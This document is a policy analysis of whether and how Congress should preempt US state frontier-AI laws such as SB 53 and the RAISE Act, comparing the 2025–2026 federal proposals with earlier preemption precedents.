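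On 11 December Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states by other means:

- The Justice Department was to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.
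- The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The FTC was to explain when existing law on deceptive practices displaces state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order has no end date. It told officials to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI from the proposal they were drafting for Congress, but those exceptions did not limit the lawsuits. The order also created no safety duties for AI companies. Sponsors of the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the order, objected that the order offered no federal protections to replace the state laws it targeted, according to Capitol Releases.

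The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's case against Colorado three months later. Under the order, the department could support a constitutional challenge, but it had no federal AI statute to enforce against the state. As in *Mozilla v. FCC*, the FCC would need authority from Congress before it could override state AI rules.

### The White House framework of March 2026

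In March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that Congress stop states from regulating the development of AI, which it treats as inherently interstate. States also could not penalise a developer for what someone else illegally did with its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The framework would most clearly override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop models.

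Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. The framework proposed some federal protections for children, but it recommended against creating a new federal agency to regulate AI, favoring existing regulators and industry standards instead. The proposed override had no expiry date.

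The politics changed the following month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, administration officials who had dismissed national-security risks from AI began to discuss testing models before release. In early June Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public.

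### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It combined preemption with binding federal duties for frontier developers. The earlier proposals had not included such duties.

*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would also preserve general laws, common-law remedies, and state laws on what happens once a model is available for use.

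Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace state laws including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a word the draft does not distinguish from preemption.

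The federal replacement borrows heavily from state laws. Bullock points out that some of its transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk. The slower federal deadline would replace New York's 72-hour one, much as the 3-day deadline was replaced in the hypothetical accident-report example.

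On other points the draft is stricter than the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would require companies to report some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone, though it omits the states' category for models that deceive their developers. IAPP's *A View from DC* contrasts the draft's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day with the states' caps of $1 million to $3 million. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million under the draft, but at most $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

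The draft also required audits twice a year by organisations that CAISI would license. CAISI could write rules on auditors' independence and revoke their licences, powers that no Illinois agency clearly has. State attorneys general could request the audit reports and sue developers, but their cases would pause if the federal government sued over the same violation.

The audit system also had weaknesses. Injured people could not sue an auditor over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the auditor's wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. Bullock adds that it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate and the company ignored the finding. The audit requirement would also expire after three years, along with the override.

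The draft could have left whistleblowers in California worse off. It protects employees who report a violation of federal law, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law. If preemption removed SB 53's whistleblower section, employees who report such lawful dangers would lose their specific protection.

Safety groups mostly opposed the preemption clause, even when they liked other parts of the draft. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The group ran advertisements against the clause in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the focus on catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

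### What does "specifically regulating" mean?

The sponsors' list of displaced laws would not bind a court. Judges would start with the words "specifically regulating", which Bullock says no existing preemption statute uses. He compares them with CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", which a judge can apply by checking whether the state law mentions commercial email. Under "specifically", the judge might instead have to look at what the law does.

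Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effects, because they have done so with comparable clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California rule that only banned the sale of certain meat, reasoning that any state could otherwise regulate slaughterhouses by calling its rule a sales ban. On this view, a state AI law is preempted if its main function is to regulate development, or if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they train a model.

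He therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law and parts of a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also preempt child-safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's. He is more concerned about the laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its dangers harder to deny.

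Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft says "artificial intelligence model" development. The draft defines a model as a set of learned numerical weights. Only a few companies build frontier models, while a vast number of businesses build products on models that others have trained. State laws often call both groups "developers", but the draft would count building products on existing models as deployment, which states could still regulate.

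This is a good answer for several of Bullock's examples. Most businesses covered by Colorado's law don't train models. Texas's attorney general can't seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed. Idaho's law regulates whoever offers a chatbot to the public, and that company can usually comply by using age settings, warnings or filters. Out of Control accepts that the draft might displace California's training-data law and some of its privacy rules on training automated decision tools.

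The remaining disagreement is over laws that companies can't satisfy without retraining their models. Suppose a state bans chatbots from describing suicide methods to children. If a filter between the model and the user works well enough, the law isn't preempted on either reading. If only retraining works, Bullock expects the law to be preempted. *Out of Control* doubts that a court would find that a law about chatbots "specifically" regulates model development just because it forces a change to the model.

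The exception for deployed models makes this harder to resolve. It preserves any state law "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. Read literally, it would let a state ban companies from offering any model that hadn't passed a particular test during training, which is close to the sales ban in *Harris*. It might even save parts of SB 53, since developers publish their reports when they release a model and many incidents happen after release. The sponsors clearly did not intend that, so a court would have to read the exception more narrowly than it is written, and nobody can be sure how narrowly.

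DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) was similarly cautious, concluding that the clause "could" preempt several state laws on developers, including the three frontier laws. Most existing state AI laws would probably survive, as *Out of Control* argues, but the wording would probably invite lawsuits over new ones, as Bullock argues. A state might hesitate to pass a strict chatbot law if it had to defend that law for three years.

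The two sides disagree more about the preemption clause's wording than about policy. Bullock says it would be reasonable to trade the states' audit, transparency and incident-reporting laws for strong federal versions, and that much of the opposition would fade if the clause clearly did only that. He supported the federal framework but thought the draft as written would do more harm than good.

### The July bill

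Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier sections as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. The bill replaced the disputed phrase with a list of subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would override new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving deployment and use to the states. This was much closer to the trade Bullock had suggested. But the override no longer had an expiry date, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, so states would have given up fewer powers but for longer.

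The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also change which companies the rules cover. It defines a developer as "large" if over the previous three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold can miss. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need assessments by licensed organisations.

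The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could prevent a company from publishing a framework as thin as xAI's. It also restored the reporting category for deceptive models and would require companies to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt.

The House did not vote on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. By October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push an AI bill of their choosing through Congress between the November elections and the new year, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The candidates included the FRONTIER Act and a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were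 reportedly negotiating, though the two senators appeared to be far from a deal.

### The position on 6 December 2026

The newest proposals leave stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

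| Proposal | Main federal rule | Who evaluates models | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | None |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Independent organisations | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards, plus liability when a model's unintended actions harm third parties | Government staff working inside AI companies | None |

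These proposals would set federal minimums that states could exceed. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, for example, a developer would need federal approval to release a model and would still have to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment, and state laws would stay in force in the meantime, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

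None of the three is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act draft, backed by one Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy, was the only one with support from both parties. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, but he had not formally joined her revised bill. The change in the newest bills also doesn't mean that Republicans have given up on preemption. The revised FRONTIER Act dropped the override and lost its Republican co-author's formal support at the same time, though it is unclear from the available reports whether one caused the other.

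The administration is also seeking some safeguards without a statute. Its AI task force has asked frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The request doesn't displace Illinois's audit law or any other state rule.

SB 53 therefore remains enforceable. The RAISE Act and Colorado's new law are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the current Congress ends.

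## How the AI proposals compare with the earlier cases

A bill that overrides state AI laws has to settle several questions, including when the override starts, how much state law it covers and whether it ever ends. No earlier statute is a good match on all of them, so it helps to compare one question at a time.

### When the override starts

The 2025 moratorium would have displaced state laws before any federal standard existed. It most resembles the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017, which would have removed state performance rules for driverless cars before NHTSA had written federal ones. But that bill left the federal rules to an agency that already regulated cars. Bullock recalls that most supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write a federal framework later. The moratorium's text did not require Congress to do so.

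The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 was closer to CAN-SPAM, because it put its transparency and reporting duties in the statute itself. Its audit requirement was different, because a developer can't hire a federally licensed auditor until an agency has licensed one, whereas a retailer could add an unsubscribe link on the day CAN-SPAM took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have had up to a year after enactment to hire an auditor. Illinois's audit law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG, so the draft could have displaced it months before the first federal audit was due.

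Congress also has a practical reason to write the federal rule first. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that working out the rule often helps Congress see which state powers it needs to remove.

### Floor or ceiling

The newest AI bills would set floors, as the SAFE Bet Act would for sports betting. The usual objection to a floor is duplication, which can be expensive, as it is for money transmitters with 49 state licences.

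The state frontier laws partly address this. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that California, New York and Illinois each let developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard. The state must first decide that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to its own. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. These clauses weaken any claim of implied preemption, since it is hard to argue that a state obstructs a federal rule it has agreed to accept.

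The betting comparison fails where a state regulates how companies train models. A sportsbook can apply different limits in each state by checking where its customers are. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's training rule could affect everyone. This is a good argument for a federal ceiling on training rules, but a much weaker one for a ceiling on disclosure rules, because publishing a document in California doesn't change the product sold in Ohio.

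### Expiry dates

The internet tax moratorium is the obvious precedent for a temporary override, and it became permanent. The Cato Institute cites it, along with Section 230, as an example of Congress preventing a disruptive patchwork of state laws.

An AI override might be harder to renew, because renewing one after a serious accident would look like protecting the companies responsible. But an override can have lasting effects even if it expires on time. New York has little reason to keep staff in an office that can't enforce anything, so the state might not be ready to resume enforcement after three years.

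Three years is also a long time in AI. In November 2025, Bullock pointed out that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier, and suggested a two-year limit for narrow categories of state law. An article in Lawfare applies similar reasoning to state laws, arguing that those without expiry dates tend to stay on the books long after they are useful. It treats SB 53 as a partial exception because California must regularly reassess the law's definitions.

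### How much state law to displace

Bullock proposes that an override should cover roughly the same subjects as the federal rule that comes with it. If Congress protected AI whistleblowers and required transparency from frontier developers, it would displace state laws on those two subjects but not state rules on self-driving cars. Nuclear power is a precedent for this approach. Courts have held that federal law displaces state rules on building and operating nuclear plants, as well as state laws motivated by concern about radiation, but many other state laws still apply.

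The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version of this trade. Congress would impose slightly stronger transparency duties than the states do and, for three years, override state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental-health category is too broad, because Ball probably meant only AI systems that provide therapy. Bullock still prefers the proposal to a ban on regulating "AI", since legislators can at least see what they would be giving up.

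Congressional drafts have instead tried to separate the development of a model from its use. The closest precedent is the division between regulating vehicles and regulating drivers, which driving software has blurred. AI agents may similarly blur the line between development and use. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that some agents adjust their own parameters while people are using them, so development doesn't always end when deployment begins.

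A federal override limited to AI development might displace few state laws. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* surveyed state AI bills and concluded that fears of losing most state AI law don't match what states are enacting. It also warned that a rule about use can force a developer to rebuild its model. The number of laws displaced is a poor measure of the effect, because the few that such an override would most clearly remove address catastrophic risk.

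The White House framework of March 2026 would also override state laws that place an "undue burden" on AI. None of the earlier statutes used that test. Judges use a similar phrase when they decide whether a state law interferes too much with interstate commerce, but they weigh the burden against the law's local benefits. Just Security objects that the framework mentions only the burden. If courts didn't have to consider benefits, they might strike down a useful safety law simply because it slowed the adoption of AI.

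### What is a "generally applicable" law?

Most proposals would spare "generally applicable" laws. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock 2025) says the phrase is at least supposed to mean laws that don't single out AI. An ordinary fraud statute passes that test, and SB 53 probably fails it. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids using any technology to copy a performer's voice without permission, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. Some other laws are also hard to classify because they burden AI more than other technologies, even though they never mention it and weren't written with it in mind. Bullock found no court decision that settles these cases and expects judges to disagree about them.

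The answer can also depend on how a judge describes the law. Suppose a state requires employers to test automated hiring tools for racial bias. A judge could call this an application of general discrimination law or a special rule for AI. The justices in *Durnell* disagreed in the same way about whether the federal duty was to use an approved label or to give an adequate warning.

Just Security argues that the phrase has no history in preemption statutes. This slightly overstates the case, since CAN-SPAM made a similar exception for general laws on trespass, contract and fraud. But it is usually easy to tell whether a law is about email. AI can set prices, screen tenants and give medical advice, so it will be hard to tell whether many more laws are about AI.

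Preserving a general law also doesn't guarantee that it covers AI. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product-liability law doesn't apply, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use it for therapy. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislators that existing law is enough and then telling judges that it doesn't apply. Defendants may make any reasonable argument, but legislators shouldn't count on these laws until courts have ruled.

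The platform cases are the best guide to how the AI proposals might work in practice. States used ordinary consumer-protection law to get a large settlement from Meta, so Castro has some reason to trust general laws. But the settlement came many years after the alleged harm began, and lawsuits are better suited to frequent injuries than to one rare disaster. Suits under general laws could also be preempted, as the Supreme Court found in *Geier* despite a clause that seemed to save the suit.

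The White House framework would protect developers whose models other people misuse, which goes further than leaving general laws alone. This protection resembles Section 230, which shields websites that carry what their users wrote, but an AI model may have written a fraudulent email itself.

### State enforcement and federal agencies

Congress let states enforce the federal rules on nutrition labels and spam, and the June draft would have done the same for frontier AI. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and the auditors' findings, and auditors could refer violations to them. State officials brought only three suits in the CAN-SPAM Act's first two years, so the power to enforce may achieve little by itself. Access to information matters more for AI than it did for spam, because anyone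 can see a spam message but outsiders rarely know whether a company ran the safety tests it promised.

*Mozilla v. FCC* is the closest precedent for an agency acting without Congress, and it favours the states. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency planning in several places, concludes that Congress would generally have to act before federal law could displace the state frontier laws, despite the executive order of December 2025. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The SEC and CFTC had better arguments than an AI agency would, because Congress had given them power over securities and futures exchanges, while no agency has comparable power over AI models.

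Money is another way to put pressure on states. The Center for American Progress (2025) calculated that the Senate's revised moratorium probably put the full $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, not just the $500 million the bill would have added. None of the older overrides worked this way. A rich state could refuse the money more easily than a poor one, so the protection people kept would have depended partly on their state's budget.

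### One incident report under four federal designs

A single reporting duty illustrates the differences. Suppose New York's law is in force and requires a report within 72 hours. On 1 January 2028, one of four possible federal statutes takes effect. Three of the four require a federal agency to have its own reporting rule in force by 1 January 2029, with a 15-day deadline for reports. A developer then loses control of a model and someone is injured, but there is no further danger that would require a faster report.

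| Federal design | Owed in 2028 | Owed in 2029 and 2030 | Owed from 2031 | If the federal rule is two years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium with no federal rule | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until 2038, then a state report within 72 hours | Not applicable |
| Three-year preemption with a federal rule | Nothing | Federal report within 15 days | Both reports | Nothing until 2031, then both |
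| State law lasts until a federal standard takes effect, as for vehicles | State report within 72 hours | Federal report within 15 days | Federal report within 15 days | State report until 2031, then federal report |
| Federal floor | State report within 72 hours | Both reports | Both reports | State report until 2031, then both |

Under the moratorium, New York's statute would remain law but have no effect. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees* quotes the House text as providing that no state "may enforce" its AI laws during the ten years. Read literally, that might let New York penalise a company in 2038 for failing to make a report in 2030, but a court could well find this unfair. An injured person could still sue under general law, though officials might not learn much about the incident until the case was well advanced.

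The three-year design depends heavily on the agency issuing its rule on time. Even if it does, developers would not have to report to anyone for one year. If the rule is two years late, the override becomes an unintended three-year moratorium. The June draft avoids most of this risk because the 15-day deadline is in the statute, although CAISI would still have to set up a way to receive reports.

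If preemption were triggered as it is in vehicle safety law, existing state protections would stay in force until a federal rule took effect. If a court later struck down that rule, New York's deadline would apply again. In *Freightliner v. Myrick*, truck manufacturers lost their preemption defence because no federal braking standard was in effect. The weakness of this design is that a lenient federal rule would still displace a stricter state one. There would also be disputes over whether two rules cover the same subject. For example, if the federal rule didn't mention models that deceive their developers, New York could probably keep requiring reports about them.

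Starting in 2029, a floor would require both reports, but one report sent within 72 hours might satisfy both requirements if the two governments asked for the same information. California's deadlines match those in the June draft, so the state could easily accept the federal report instead. Davis Polk explains that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services would decide whether to accept a federal alternative. That office would probably not consider 15 days equivalent to 72 hours.

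The designs also differ in how agency delay affects companies. Delay leaves companies without a duty under a moratorium or an early override, but it leaves the state rule in place under the vehicle design or a floor. Under the vehicle design, a company that dislikes the state rule has a reason to press the agency to finish. That reason hasn't been enough to produce a federal driving standard, but a reporting deadline is much easier to write than a test of how a car should drive.

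### A national industry with few companies

Supporters of preemption are right that frontier AI is a national market. Fu and Phillips-Robins say this is because large models are fairly similar products, are very expensive to develop, and cost relatively little to provide to each additional customer. Food manufacturers and carmakers won national rules in comparable markets, but they accepted binding federal standards in return.

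A related complaint is that large states end up governing small ones. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog compares this to early New York charging ships a fee to pass through its waters. The concern is real, since California's net-neutrality law changed AT&T's service across the country. The current frontier AI laws impose less on other states because they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. Residents of other states had no say in these laws, but they can read the plans too, and it is hard to see what they have lost.

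Federal oversight is more practical when there are only a few developers, because one agency could study each of them closely, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with power plants. That is a reason to create such an agency, but if Congress displaced state laws before doing so, states would lose their own oversight with no federal agency to take its place.

The small number of companies also weakens a different argument for preemption. Castro says that big firms can hire lawyers to handle 50 sets of rules while small innovators get crushed. That was a fair description of money-transmitter licensing. But the main duties in the frontier laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws could still have some effect on start-ups that build on those developers' models. According to S&P Global, policy experts at Engine, a group that represents start-ups,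 feared that New York's transparency and audit requirements would make building on those models harder. Illinois has since become the state that requires audits.

None of the five older technologies is a good precedent for the national-security argument. Nuclear power is a closer one, since the federal government took over its safety regulation almost completely. Castro argues that federal policymakers consider security and competition with China, while states don't. Just Security replies that these are reasons for Congress to regulate, but don't show why states must stop regulating. In June 2026, the administration used export controls against an Anthropic model while SB 53 was in force, which supports that reply. A state rule could still cause a security problem if it made companies publish something dangerous, which would justify overriding that particular rule.

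### What the state laws cost, and whether they conflict

The largest cost estimates come from opponents of state regulation. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection against what happened.

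*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), examines California's own assessment of its rules on automated decisions. The assessment assumed that programmers would need 240 to 360 hours to make the necessary changes, which at $91.14 an hour comes to $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. AEI finds the assessment "a little more opaque" about this cost, which rests partly on the assessors' understanding of the work. The estimates are of little use for judging the frontier laws, which apply to different companies and require different work.

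None of these figures measures what SB 53 has cost a developer since January 2026. The amount is probably small for the largest companies. Ten additional employees at $400,000 each would cost a developer $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue at the $500 million threshold. Delaying a model could cost much more, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to wait for the state's approval. Even the App Association, a trade group that warns of heavy costs, told S&P Global that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

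Advocates of preemption often cite the number of state bills, and Crenshaw notes that legislators introduced more than 1,100 related to AI in 2025, but most bills never pass. New York University counted 107 AI laws enacted in 41 states in 2024, many of them on narrow subjects. Twenty-two states, for example, banned using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other sexual images without consent. States can have different laws on that subject without forcing a developer to build a separate model for each.

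In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict between state AI laws was plausible but hadn't happened. State laws on frontier AI have since become more alike. CCIA, a technology trade association, had warned that differences between California's and New York's bills could create many compliance questions. New York then amended its law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the laws of California, New York and Illinois appear to be intentionally coordinated. According to CSIS, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities.

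The remaining differences mostly create duplicate work. A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, much as it could in the accident-report example. Two offices would still receive the report, and each could ask its own questions.

Conflict is more likely over what chatbots may say. Castro worries that conservative and liberal states will each try to dictate how AI discusses subjects such as abortion. If one state required a statement that another prohibited, a company would at least need separate versions for the two states. Such a conflict would be a strong case for a federal rule on what chatbots may say, but not for also displacing state laws that require incident reports.

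### Speed, severe harm and slow agencies

Opponents of preemption say that AI changes too quickly for Congress to set rules that stay in place for years. Children's privacy is a good precedent for this concern. The FTC went twelve years between its last two revisions of the COPPA rule, and the statute still covers only children under 13, while states moved faster to protect teenagers.

Rapid change is a problem for state laws too. California's computing threshold for defining a frontier model could become outdated as easily as a federal one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The June draft would have required CAISI to recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2028. Rapid change is therefore a better argument against long overrides, and against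 detailed rules at either level, than for leaving everything to the states.

The older cases are least useful for understanding catastrophic harm. Crypto customers sometimes got their money back, and weak spam rules led at worst to more spam. Driverless cars can kill people, but regulators can learn from one crash before many more happen, as California did when it suspended Cruise. With an AI-assisted biological attack, regulators might not be able to learn from the first incident in time to prevent a catastrophe.

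The possibility of an AI catastrophe supports both sides of the preemption debate. A catastrophe would cross state borders, so no single state bears the full effects of its policy, which is the usual economic reason for a national rule. The risk of catastrophe also makes any period without a rule more dangerous than it was for spam or mortgages. People who fear catastrophe can therefore reasonably want a strong federal standard and still oppose displacing state laws before it takes effect.

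Bullock adds that preempting state laws could eventually hurt the industry. If serious harms appeared while states were powerless, Congress might respond with much harsher rules than companies would otherwise have faced. FOSTA is a small precedent, since Congress passed that blunt law after courts had blocked action against Backpage for years.

The claim that federal rulemaking is slow has the most support. The SEC took 17 years to replace the state fraud disqualifications that Congress had displaced, and regulators missed their deadline even for stablecoins, where the central rule was simple. The GENIUS Act allowed for such delays by setting a start date that didn't depend on the regulators. An AI statute could similarly make the state deadline the federal default until the agency finished its own rule.

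Some delay also comes from disagreement about what the rules should achieve. Rubenstein argues in *Federalism & Algorithms* that Americans are nowhere near agreeing on the aims of national AI policy, and that too little friction between governments can be as dangerous as too much. Castro would say that removing the states' power is the way to force an agreement. The stablecoin law is a counterexample, because Congress agreed on it while New York was still free to enforce its own rules.
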